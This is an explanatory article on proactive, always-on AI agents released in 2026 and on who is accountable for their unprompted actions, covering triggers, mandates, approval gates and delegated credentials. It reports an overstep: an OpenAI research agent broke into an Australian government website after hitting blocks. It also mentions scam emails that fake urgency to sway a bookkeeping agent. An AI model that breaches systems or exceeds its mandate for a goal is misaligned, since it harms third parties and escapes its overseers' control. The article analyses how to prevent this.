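# AI agents that act without a prompt for each task: standing initiative and who is accountable for it

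## What is an AI agent that acts without a prompt for each task?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Early agents mostly waited for a person to type an instruction, did the job, and then waited for the next one. During 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released agents that keep working between instructions. Users connect these agents to email, calendars and business software and set out what they may do. The agents then look for occasions to act, and sometimes do so while the user is away. If one of those actions does harm, it is less clear who should be held accountable than it would be with a chatbot, because no one asked for that particular action and perhaps no one saw it happen.

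### Model, harness, tool and prompt

The model in these agents is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It takes an input, the *prompt*, returns an output, and stops. It cannot send an email or pay a bill by itself. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions, triggers and logs. A *tool* is an operation the harness makes available to the model, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or making a payment.

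These parts work in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt and descriptions of the tools. The model returns either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to search the inbox for invoices. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool if they allow it, and sends the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a finished answer. For example, Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, uses Gemini 3.5 as its model and Antigravity as its harness, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026).

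Where a safeguard sits in this loop affects whether a model's mistake can get past it. A model instructed to ask before spending money may still misjudge whether a given step counts as spending. A harness can withhold the payment tool until a person consents, whatever the model returns. Meta's product Muse has a check outside the main agent. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate agent called the Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software), and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. The Sentinel is also an agent, so presumably it can err too, but a mistaken action would reach the internet only if both agents got it wrong.

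A model always needs a prompt, since it produces nothing until it receives input. An "unprompted" agent lacks only a person's instruction for the task at hand. The harness builds the prompt instead, from a stored instruction, an incoming message, or a checklist.

### What sets an agent going

To do this, the harness needs a *trigger*, which is the clock time, event or condition that wakes an agent or starts an action. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes a full set of triggers for OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people can run on their own machines.

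Scheduled jobs are the simplest kind. The user enters a task and a time, and the scheduler stores both and starts the agent at that time. It can also deliver the output to a chat channel. A job can run once, like a reminder in 20 minutes, or recur, like a report at nine every morning.

An event can also start the work. Another program can send OpenClaw a webhook, an automatic web message reporting that something has happened, and the scheduler then starts the matching job. OpenClaw also has hooks, scripts that run when something happens inside the agent's own software, such as a restart or an incoming message. The consumer products have event triggers too. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives the example of an instruction to propose a new itinerary whenever the user's flight is delayed. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added automations that start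 when something changes in a connected app, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

OpenClaw's "heartbeat" gives the model a turn every 30 minutes by default, even if nothing in particular has happened. The harness supplies the full context of the model's main conversation and a short checklist covering the inbox, calendar and notifications. The model checks these and returns an action or none. The harness skips the turn if the checklist is empty and postpones it if the agent is busy.

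A scheduled report has both its time and its task set in advance, so it is close to an ordinary instruction given early. A heartbeat sets only the time, and the model decides whether there is a task at all. (The exact test for what counts as the agent's own initiative needs more care than this.) OpenClaw creates a task record for every scheduled run but none for a heartbeat turn, so its task records omit the turns in which the model has the most discretion.

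All of this requires a computer that stays on. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show how one company met that requirement within months. In January 2026, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran on the user's own machine. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February. In July it began running Cowork sessions remotely, so scheduled tasks could run even when none of the user's devices were online. In October it opened a preview of Claude Duet, which it describes as "a proactive agent".

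### The always-on agents of 2026

OpenClaw's users have to set it up and decide its limits themselves. They write the limits into standing orders, text files that the harness loads into every session. These grant what the developers call "permanent operating authority for defined programs", meaning lasting permission for particular kinds of work. Within these limits, the agent can run its jobs and go through its checklist without being asked, and what it must ask about depends largely on what the user has written. Users who can program can also add a plugin that intercepts each tool call before it runs.

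The large companies build approval rules into their agents. Google announced Gemini Spark at its 2026 developer conference, first for American subscribers to its most expensive plan, and later extended it to Australians on the cheaper Pro plan, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*. Spark carries out tasks the user has tied to a time or an event, such as checking each month's credit card statement for new subscription fees. Google designed it to ask before it sends communications, changes the user's data, makes purchases or submits web forms. But Google does not promise that these safeguards will always work, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive, because a user who is offline when the task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

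Muse followed in September. A user shares a goal, and Muse helps make a plan and then keeps working on it after the app has closed. It also makes unprompted suggestions based on what it has stored about the user. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta has it check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. It can do other, "low-risk" tasks without approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, so how much it does on its own depends largely on what counts as low risk.

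OpenAI's dots, introduced on September 29, have the most explicit limit on what an agent may do unasked. A dot can look through connected sources before anyone makes a request, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help pages, which say that during this research a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Users can write custom rules that give a dot more or less freedom in its other work, but those rules cannot lift the restriction on research. If a dot acts on what it finds, OpenAI's ordinary action rules and safety checks apply. A dot does have a browser and a cloud computer when it is working on an assignment. At the end of October, OpenAI also began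 letting dots text their users with updates, starting with some subscribers in the United States.

Claude Duet, which Anthropic opened to a waitlist on October 21, is aimed at professionals and small businesses. The Indian Express reported that it checks connected accounts every few hours. It also sends a briefing each morning and otherwise contacts the user only when something seems to need attention or approval. Duet must ask before sending messages, making payments, signing documents or deleting anything, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Anthropic bars it from trading securities or moving money between accounts even if the user approves. For other actions, approval comes from an automatic classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable, with no person involved. Anthropic concedes that Duet can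 misjudge urgency, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, which is a fairly central weakness in an agent that chooses when to interrupt its user.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have similar defaults for their agents. The agents may read widely and prepare work, but they must stop at an *approval gate* and get a person's consent before sending money or a message. This causes delays because the agents work asynchronously, at times that don't depend on the user sending a message or being present. The person whose consent they need may be asleep. Someone who tires of approving the same electricity bill every month has a good reason to want the gate moved.

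### A bookkeeping agent and the people around it

Suppose a small firm has given a bookkeeping agent a *mandate*, a revocable record of what an agent may do for someone, within what limits and for how long. The agent may pay invoices of up to $500 each from recurring suppliers. It must ask before paying anyone new, and it must report every morning.

Each kind of trigger has a use here. The morning report is a scheduled job, an invoice arriving by email is an event, and a periodic wake-up would let the agent notice that a bill from last week is due tomorrow. The agent's mandate is also looser than the defaults above. Duet can look through accounting software for unpaid invoices and prepare a payroll for review, but it would stop and ask before each payment. This agent can pay a familiar supplier's $300 invoice overnight, and the owner reads about it in the morning. It can't pay a regular supplier's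 $700 invoice without approval, because the limit is $500 per invoice, but the terms set no limit on the total it may pay in one night.

The firm is the agent's *sponsor*, the person or organization that gives an agent its mandate and answers for its purpose and continued operation. One person at the firm will have connected the accounts and entered the $500, and it may matter later who that was.

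A *provider* is a company that supplies the model, the agent software or the hosted service. An agent can have more than one provider. Google's Gemini Agents, a workplace product in private preview, run on Google's cloud but can use Anthropic's models, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals Gemini Agents*. A customer can give an agent its own email address, calendar and file storage. A bookkeeping agent set up this way with an Anthropic model would rely on Anthropic for the model and Google for nearly everything else. If the firm ran OpenClaw on its own machine instead, it would do some of a hosting provider's work itself.

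An *affected third party* is a person or organization that feels the effects of an agent's action but neither authorized nor supplied the agent. For the bookkeeping agent, this could be a supplier waiting to be paid. Large companies can be in this position too, and can push back. Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace, calling it an unauthorized agent and objecting to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns, saying that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Whichever company was right about security, a shopper who authorized Muse could not give permission on Amazon's behalf, and an agent that works across many services will keep encountering businesses whose consent its user cannot give.

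People who ask who is "responsible" for what an agent did may mean different things. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome by doing something or failing to do it. Accountability means being obliged to explain conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. The same party need not be responsible in all three senses. The bookkeeping agent can cause a payment but have no money of its own to cover the loss. The owner, who was asleep when the agent made the payment, may still have to explain it to a business partner or an auditor. The law sometimes makes a company pay for harm even when nobody there was careless.

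## What separates standing initiative from a prompted task?

Companies tend to call an agent "proactive" whether it sends a scheduled report or decides for itself what needs doing. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) criticizes how loosely people use the word, even for systems that only send reminders. Whether the agent decides for itself affects what its owner can later be said to have chosen. An owner who types "pay this invoice" has chosen that payment, while one who authorizes payments of up to $500 has chosen a kind of payment and lets the agent decide which ones to make.

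Initiative also differs from autonomy. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) uses "autonomy" for acting without supervision and "proactivity" for deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. A coding agent that works alone for a day on an assigned bug is very autonomous, but it didn't choose the task. An agent that notices an overdue bill and only mentions it has shown initiative with hardly any autonomy.

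Bui and Evangelopoulos sort coding agents into three levels. Reactive agents run only when a developer prompts them, and scheduled agents run at set times or on set events. Situation-aware agents watch continuously, weigh the benefit of speaking up against the cost of interrupting, can choose to stay silent, and learn from the developer's responses. From public documentation, they placed one of five deployed coding agents at the reactive level and four at the scheduled level. They found no documentation of a deployed coding agent that weighs the cost of interrupting or can choose to stay silent. This is fairly weak evidence about the products themselves, since documentation leaves things out, and the comparison predates Muse, dots and Duet.

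### What counts as an instruction

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) draws a more precise distinction. The paper is theoretical. It reports no experiments and describes no particular working system, so its definitions are best judged by how well they apply to specific cases.

Ferreira starts from what the paper calls the activation problem. Before an agent can work out how to do something, someone or something has to decide whether anything should happen now and what form it should take. An agent acting without a prompt may have to decide alone much of what a prompt would have settled.

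To count as an instruction, a message must come from an authorized source, either the person or organization the agent acts for (Ferreira's "principal") or someone else with authority over the agent. The agent has to authenticate the source and can't infer authority from the wording. An email demanding an urgent transfer may read like an order to a bookkeeping agent, but if the sender has no authority over the agent, the email is only evidence, probably of a scam.

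The message must also be addressed to the agent and tell it to act, though it need not name the action. "Handle this" is an instruction because it requires the agent to do something, even though it leaves the agent to work out what.

Finally, the message must call for action now. Ferreira writes that a standing rule adopted earlier "authorizes but does not command". This requirement is the main one that separates standing initiative from a prompted task. The bookkeeping agent's mandate allows it to pay recurring suppliers up to $500 per invoice, but doesn't require it to pay a particular $300 invoice on Tuesday night.

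An instruction doesn't widen the mandate either. Suppose the mandate requires the agent to ask before paying a new supplier, and an employee who may give the agent tasks tells it to pay one without asking. The agent still has to ask, however clear the instruction was. Only the principal can widen the mandate, and only by deliberately amending it.

### Commanded, triggered and proactive behavior

Ferreira calls behavior *commanded* when the agent selects it in service of a current instruction, and *proactive* when no current instruction prompted it and the agent itself judged that the situation warranted a decision now. A third kind of behavior is *triggered*, meaning that the trigger determined in advance whether, when and how to act. For example, a thermostat switches on the heating at a fixed temperature without assessing whether it should do so that day.

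These labels apply to individual actions, and one exchange can include actions with different labels. If the owner says "send the report" and the agent sends it and also points out a calendar clash, sending the report is commanded and pointing out the clash is proactive.

Whether the agent had permission is a separate matter. Ferreira calls proactive behavior *governed* if it lies within the permitted set, meaning everything the agent's constraints allow at that moment. Paying a familiar supplier's $300 invoice overnight is governed. Paying a $700 invoice because the agent is sure the owner would want it paid is proactive but ungoverned, even if the agent is right. Ferreira calls both payments proactive so that there is a name for initiative an agent had no right to take.

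Standing initiative is narrower than proactive behavior because it also requires a lasting authorization. The remark about the calendar could come from an agent whose authority ends with the one task it was engaged for. Ferreira calls the lasting kind of authorization a standing mandate, which persists from one task to the next. Under it, a commitment such as keeping suppliers paid can remain inactive for weeks until something makes it relevant.

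*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which compares an action with what the current request or preset rule already entails. To count as proactive, an action must include something the system itself added, such as a new occasion to help, a time to act, a subgoal or a commitment to do something in the outside world. Choosing the wording or search path for requested work doesn't count. The system must also have had a real alternative, such as staying silent, and must have chosen based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences. Its objective must include a benefit the user endorses or a benefit to a shared task.

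Neither definition counts acting on a timer the user set as proactive. The definitions differ on the steps an agent takes during a prompted task. Ferreira considers a step commanded if it serves the task, while Tang and colleagues' definition allows some steps within the task to be proactive.

### Hard cases

If the owner schedules a cash-flow report for every Friday at nine, the model still chooses the wording and the order of the figures, but the owner has decided that there will be a report and when it will arrive. Ferreira would class this as triggered, but for most purposes it might as well be commanded, because a typed request each Friday would have settled the same things. But the job could also include a line such as "and deal with anything unusual". If the agent then finds that a supplier has billed twice and writes to the supplier, the schedule explains why the agent was running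 but not why it wrote.

A wake-up that only starts an assessment is different, although a clock starts it too. Ferreira distinguishes a trigger that produces behavior directly from a "tick" that prompts the agent to look around. OpenClaw's heartbeat is a tick. If the model finds a bill due tomorrow and pays it, the payment is proactive. Classifying what an agent did therefore requires knowing both what woke it and how much was already decided when it woke.

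A prompted task remains prompted however long it runs unsupervised, although it can look like standing initiative from the outside. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on Friday evening to rewrite a payroll program, then goes away for the weekend. Twenty hours later, the agent is editing files that the developer has never opened. Nobody chose these particular edits, but they are commanded because they serve an instruction that is still in force. If the agent also notices that the company's website certificate is about to expire and renews it, the renewal is proactive because it serves no instruction.

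Suppose at hour 20 the agent emails an outside payroll company to ask for a missing specification. The email is commanded under Ferreira's definition, since it serves the rewrite. Tang and colleagues could call it proactive, because a request to rewrite a program doesn't obviously entail contacting another company. Their test seems better for spotting overreach within a task, and Ferreira's for tracing who started the work.

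An agent can seriously overreach while carrying out an assigned task, without any standing initiative. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website after running into blocks, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. In Ferreira's terms, this is most naturally described as commanded behavior outside the permitted set, because the agent was still pursuing its assigned task.

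Ferreira gives a borderline example in which an agent infers a follow-up task from a conversation. An always-present assistant with permission to listen hears a colleague ask its user to send a revised report by Friday, and the user agrees. Nobody has addressed the assistant, and the colleague has no authority over it, so it has received no instruction. But it has a standing commitment to look after the user's obligations, so it notes the deadline, sees that Friday is full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It waits for a break in the conversation to mention any of this, and it leaves the sending to the user because its rules forbid sending messages without confirmation. Ferreira classes all of these steps as governed proactive behavior.

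The same would be true if the user told the colleague, "My assistant can send it." That sentence names an action for the agent but isn't addressed to it. An agent that treated it as an instruction would be acting on an overheard remark, and the user may only have been making conversation.

Delegation between agents makes classification harder. Suppose the bookkeeping agent notices the bill due tomorrow and asks a second agent to check the amount. The second agent has been told to act now by a source with authority over it, so its work is commanded, even though no person gave the command. The second agent's log alone would show an ordinary prompted task, and a reader would have to trace the instructions back to discover that the task began with the first agent's initiative.

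Ferreira adds that the second agent in such a chain may do only what the first agent granted it, so authority can shrink from one agent to the next but can't grow. The bookkeeping agent can't get around its $500 limit by asking another agent to pay $700. If several parties impose hard limits, the agent may do only what all of them allow.

### Identity and the two senses of "asynchronous"

Microsoft sorts agents differently in the documentation for its agent identity platform. *Assistive* or *interactive* agents work on demand for a signed-in user, with permission to act on that user's behalf. *Autonomous* agents run in the background under their own identity. The distinction matters to administrators because it determines whose permissions an agent uses and which account appears in the records.

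But the split doesn't show whether anyone asked for an action. Microsoft's examples of autonomous work include processing scheduled maintenance tasks, which may leave the agent no choice about whether or when to act. Microsoft also supports refresh tokens, renewable credentials that let an agent continue in the background with a user's authority. An agent could use one to go through the user's inbox overnight and draft a reply on its own initiative, but under the user's identity. Conversely, an agent with its own mailbox could carry out a request that a manager had just emailed.

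The word "asynchronous" is similarly ambiguous. For accountability, it matters that the agent may act while its user is away, but engineers often mean something else by the word. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) observe that language-model agents normally read, think and act in sequence, then read again. Their software instead runs several processes of the same model at once, with overlapping memory. One process can reason about a problem while another summarizes the reasoning for the user, and new input can arrive without waiting for either to finish. They tried this on streaming video, video games and system monitoring.

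An agent can be asynchronous in one sense but not the other. A voice assistant that listens while it talks is technically asynchronous, though its user is present and giving it instructions. An agent that wakes every half hour, reads the inbox, thinks and then acts works in strict turns, even if its user is asleep.

### Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

An agent with no instruction needs some way to decide whether an occasion is worth acting on, and Ferreira proposes an *activation gate* for this. The agent holds several standing commitments, such as keeping suppliers paid and keeping the owner informed. For each commitment that the situation calls on, it computes a *readiness*, λ, the degree to which that commitment should surface now. The commitment passes the gate if λ is greater than a threshold, ϑ.

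The threshold rises when the matter is sensitive, the action is risky or close to the limit of the agent's authority, the agent is unsure, or an interruption would be especially disruptive. It falls when the matter is urgent or when doing nothing could cause harm. If several commitments meet the threshold, the agent chooses one by weighing each commitment's priority and how strongly the situation calls for it.

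Passing the gate means only that the situation warrants a decision. The agent then picks the best permitted behavior for the commitment, which may be to ask, wait or act on the world. If two options would both work, Ferreira requires the agent to prefer the one with the smaller footprint. An option's footprint covers the changes it makes, the resources it uses, how irreversible it is and the burden it leaves behind.

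An agent can therefore be silent either because nothing passed the gate or because something did and the agent decided not to act. An outside observer cannot tell which unless the harness records the gate's result.

Ferreira leaves the formulas for readiness, threshold and value to whoever builds the system. Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives actual numbers for a much older rule. It describes LookOut, a program that worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check. Horvitz trained the estimator on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

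LookOut chose whichever option had the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

expected utility of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing, with different values. Each option is a straight line when plotted against p, and the threshold between two options is the value of p where their lines cross.

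Suppose an agent gains 10 points for an action the person wants, loses 40 for one they don't want, and loses 1 for asking. Doing nothing scores 0. Suppose also that the person answers at once and correctly, and that the agent follows the answer.

| Option | If the action is wanted | If it is unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −40 | 50p − 40 |
| Ask | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

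Acting is worth 50p − 40, asking is worth 10p − 1, and doing nothing is worth zero. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.1, and acting beats asking when p is above 0.975, so the agent should ask whenever p is between those two values. An agent that considers only whether to act or do nothing will act whenever p is above 0.8. At p = 0.9, it will therefore act, which is worth 5, when asking is worth 8.

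The gain of 10 doesn't affect the 0.975 threshold, because a wanted action happens whether or not the agent asks first. Skipping the question saves 1 and risks 40, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 40. If an unwanted action does 400 in harm, that chance must be below 1 in 400, so p must be above 0.9975. This is a good reason for approval gates on payments and messages, where a mistake can do serious harm and a question takes little effort. The same reasoning supports the owner who is tired of approving the same electricity bill. If annoyance raises the burden of asking to 5 and a mistake still does 40 in harm, acting beats asking above p = 0.875.

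The calculation changes when the owner isn't there to answer. Suppose the agent asks at two in the morning, the owner replies at seven, and the delay halves the gain from a wanted action. Asking is then worth 5p − 1, and acting is better above p = 0.867. If the opportunity will be gone by morning, asking is worth nothing, and the agent should act above p = 0.8. The owner's absence therefore strengthens the case for acting alone, even though it also means nobody can catch a mistake.

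Often the agent can wait. If the invoice isn't due until Friday, the agent loses almost nothing by putting the question in the morning report. Horvitz built a version of this into LookOut. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer emails before accepting help, so the program waited longer to offer it. Tang and colleagues point out that waiting also lets the agent keep observing, and it may learn something that settles the question.

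Urgency, by contrast, lowers the bar for acting, and Ferreira lists as an open problem that a message can fake it. In the worked example, if failing to make a wanted payment now costs 20, the threshold between acting and doing nothing falls from 0.8 to about 0.57. The threshold between acting and asking stays at 0.975, provided the answer arrives in time. A quick question is therefore a good defense against a false alarm, but a scammer can get around it by writing when the owner is asleep.

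Horvitz's rule depends on numbers that are hard to get. Near the upper threshold, the agent's estimate of p has to be accurate to within about a percentage point, and someone has to assign values to the outcomes. LookOut let users set the thresholds directly, which is easier but still requires them to judge where the thresholds should be. In Horvitz's account, the values measure what each outcome is worth to the user, so harm to a supplier or a stranger counts only if someone adds it.

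p is the chance that the user *wants* the action, not the chance that the agent is allowed to take it. Tang and colleagues keep permission in a separate record, which changes only when the system verifies that the user has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it. The user's habit of accepting the agent's suggestions doesn't change the record. Ferreira's agent also chooses only among permitted behaviors. So paying the $700 invoice without approval isn't an option, even if the agent is 99.9% sure that the owner would agree.

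### The objection that it is all a matter of degree

Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a person gives it, such as a task, credentials or tools. Degioanni added that much of what looks like autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them." On this view, standing initiative differs from a prompted task only in degree, because a mandate leaves more unspecified than a prompt does.

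It's true that somebody set the bookkeeping agent in motion by installing it, connecting the bank account and setting the $500 limit. Ferreira, too, treats agency as a matter of degree above a certain minimum. But the difference can still matter. An employer who tells a bookkeeper to pay invoice 118 has decided that it should be paid. If the employer instead hires a bookkeeper to keep the bills paid, that also sets things in motion, but the employer hasn't made the decision about invoice 118.

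It helps to ask who settles whether to act, when to act and how. For the bookkeeping agent, the answers change with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Whether to act | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay invoice 118 now" | Owner | Owner | Mostly owner |
| "Handle this invoice" | Owner | Owner | Agent |
| A report every Friday at nine | Owner | Owner | Mostly owner |
| A rule to pay each recurring invoice under $500 when it arrives | Owner, for all such invoices at once | Whoever sends the invoice | Mostly owner |
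| A periodic wake-up, with authority to pay up to $500 | Agent | Agent | Agent, within the mandate |

In a prompted task, Degioanni's blanks are mostly about how to do the task. Even those can be dangerous, as the Australian break-in showed. With standing initiative, the agent also decides whether and when to act. An owner who asked for invoice 118 to be paid can compare the payment with the request. If the agent makes a payment overnight under the mandate, there is no request to compare it with, so the owner has to judge whether this was a sensible occasion to use the authority. That is harder, and two reasonable people could disagree about it.

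People can also give an agent only partial control over how it acts. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that prepare material without presenting it, agents that suggest something for review, and agents that execute without further confirmation. OpenAI's dots, whose research is read-only, have a lot of freedom to decide whether and when to look, but very little power to change anything as a result.

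The owner can also reclaim some decisions by writing a narrower rule. "Keep our suppliers paid" leaves the agent to notice what is owed and decide when to pay it, while "Pay the electricity bill on the 15th if it is under $200" leaves it almost nothing to decide. The narrower rule is easier to answer for, but an agent that follows only such rules won't notice a bill that everyone forgot to write a rule for.

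## What makes an unprompted action authorized?

An unprompted action is authorized if the agent's mandate permits it and the person who gave the mandate had the right to permit it. Whether the software lets the agent take the action and whether the sponsor would want it are separate questions, and for the bookkeeping agent the answers can differ.

| Payment | Can the agent make it? | Does the mandate permit it? | Would the owner want it? |
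|---|---|---|---|
| A regular supplier's $300 invoice, due tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A regular supplier's $700 invoice, due tomorrow | Yes, unless something blocks it | No | Probably |
| A regular supplier's $300 invoice that the owner is disputing by phone | Yes | Yes | No |
| A $300 invoice, after the bank connection has lapsed | No | Yes | Yes |

If the agent pays the disputed invoice, the payment is authorized even though it leaves the owner worse off. The owner can prevent this by telling the agent about disputes or by narrowing the mandate. For the $700 invoice, the remedy is instead to remove the agent's ability to pay it.

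An agent can often do much more than anyone meant to permit. According to documentation from before its August 2026 release, OpenClaw by default lets agents run commands on the user's machine without approval prompts if the setup has a single trusted operator. The developers call this intentional. It is convenient, but it leaves the owner to think of everything the agent shouldn't do.

### The parts of a standing order

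OpenClaw's *Standing orders* divides an agent's lasting authority into programs of work, each with four parts. One sample program handles a firm's finances.

The *scope* is what the agent may do. In the finance sample, the agent may process transaction data, generate reports and send summaries. Payments aren't on the list, so an agent that paid a bill under this program would exceed its authority even if it had a working bank connection. OpenClaw also recommends listing what the agent must not do. Its sample for a weekly status report forbids sending the report outside the organization, changing the source data, or skipping a week because the figures look bad.

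The *triggers* determine when the work happens. The finance program runs when a new data file arrives, or once a month. OpenClaw's developers warn that standing orders "become suggestions" without a scheduled job to start the work.

The *approval gates* cover kinds of action that always need a person's consent. In the finance sample, the agent can analyze freely, but its recommendations need the owner's approval. In a sample for social media, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has standing approval, even if the owner had to correct every post. It would be safer to grant standing approval only after a run of posts that needed no correction.

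The *escalation rules* cover circumstances in which the agent must stop or tell someone, whatever it was doing. The finance agent must ask about any transaction it doesn't recognize. If processing still fails after two retries, it must report the failure rather than guess. It must also immediately alert the owner to any single item over $500. An alert is weaker than an approval gate because the agent doesn't have to wait for the owner's answer.

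The template has no place for an end date or for the name of whoever granted the authority. OpenClaw advises users to start with narrow authority, widen it as trust builds, and keep the orders up to date. This is sensible, but if a user forgets to update the orders, the agent will keep working under the original ones indefinitely.

### Which limits the software enforces

Standing orders are text, usually in a file called AGENTS.md, and they work only if the model reads, understands and follows them. OpenClaw automatically loads certain named files but not arbitrary files in subfolders, so the model may never read an order saved in the wrong place.

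Other limits apply however the model interprets its written instructions. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a tool policy that determines which tools are available to the agent. In that policy, a denial always overrides a permission. A separate control, the sandbox, determines where the tools run. According to claw-stack, an unofficial guide, AGENTS.md describes expected behavior, but the agent can't call a denied tool regardless of what the file contains.

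The tool policy filters tools by name and ignores their effects, so it can miss actions it was meant to block. If a user denies the tool for writing files but allows the one for running commands, the agent can still write files by running a command. An owner who removes the payment tool but leaves a browser logged in to the bank hasn't stopped the agent from paying. A name filter also can't distinguish a $300 payment from a $700 one, so enforcing the bookkeeping agent's $500 limit requires something that reads the amount, such as a plugin that inspects each tool call or a limit at the bank.

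OpenClaw can also enforce approval gates in software, at least for commands on the user's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, if a command needs approval and no approval screen is reachable, the harness refuses it unless the user has changed that default. An approval given hours later covers only the command as the agent originally submitted it, and the harness rejects the run if the command or its working folder has changed since. One optional mode sends unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer before any person, so it doesn't suit users who want a person to decide.

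Triggers are fairly easy to enforce because the scheduler runs outside the model. OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes a default 60-minute limit on many unattended runs, which the scheduler enforces by stopping the job. Escalation rules are the hardest of the four to enforce. Software can count failures, and OpenClaw switches off a recurring job after ten failed runs in a row. But software can't flag a strange invoice unless somebody has defined "strange" in terms a program can check.

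### Credentials with limits built in

The bank cannot see a limit set inside the harness, so if the harness fails, the bank has no reason to refuse the payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the outside service enough information to enforce the limit itself.

South and colleagues build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program access a user's account on another service without the user's password. The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the program receives a *token*, a digital pass that it presents with each request. The service can then refuse anything outside the scopes. Calendar apps already work this way. In the paper's example of an agent that books flights, the user could put a credit card number and a budget in the prompt, but the budget would then depend on the model behaving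 reliably and resisting manipulation. South and colleagues would instead store the card with the booking service and have software enforce a spending limit.

It also matters whose identity the agent uses. If the owner gives the bookkeeping agent the owner's own bank password, the bank can't distinguish the agent's payments from the owner's, so it can't apply a tighter limit to the agent. The owner also can't cut the agent off without changing the password. Giving the agent its own identity avoids these problems, but the bank then needs to know whom the agent is acting for. South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that agents should act under explicit delegation instead of impersonating users. They should prove what a user has allowed them to do while remaining identifiable as separate from that user. Some agents will need to act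 both as themselves and on a user's behalf. For example, the bookkeeping agent might send its morning report from its own mailbox and pay bills on the owner's behalf.

South and colleagues propose a delegation credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and the contexts in which they apply, information about the user, and cryptographic signatures that let others check the credential. A service can use the credential to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent needs.

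An agent's properties can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process a specialist's video assessment, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat. If the credentials had recorded the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

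South and colleagues also want software to translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a computer can check. "Up to $500 per invoice" is easy to translate, but somebody would have to decide what "Keep our suppliers happy" means before a bank could enforce it.

Better credentials can't remove the conflict between standing initiative and the principle of least privilege. Security engineers try to follow this principle by giving a program only the access its task requires, but with standing initiative, nobody knows the tasks in advance. The owner can either authorize more access than the agent will turn out to need or approve each step as it comes up. South's white paper warns that users facing thousands of requests will approve them by reflex, and reflexive approval is a weak safeguard.

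### Getting consent from someone who is away

When the agent does have to request authorization, it needs a way to reach the person. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), also from the OpenID Foundation, lets a program request authorization when the user isn't at the screen where the program is running. The program sends an authorization server a request that specifies the user and the access requested. The server contacts the user on another device, typically a phone. If the user approves, the server gives the program a token. If the user refuses or the request expires, the program gets no token.

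This would suit the $700 invoice. The agent could request access for one payment, and a short message on the owner's phone could give the supplier and the amount. The message needs to be specific because an owner who approves "payment request from bookkeeping agent" hasn't really considered the $700. The request also has to stay open long enough for the owner to see it, since one sent at two in the morning that expires after ten minutes would lapse while the owner is asleep.

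CIBA can send the owner a request for approval, but the owner may be asleep when it arrives. The alternative is to get consent beforehand. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases, using digitally signed permissions called mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a buyer who is present sees and approves the exact basket, while a buyer who will be away approves limits that the eventual basket must meet.

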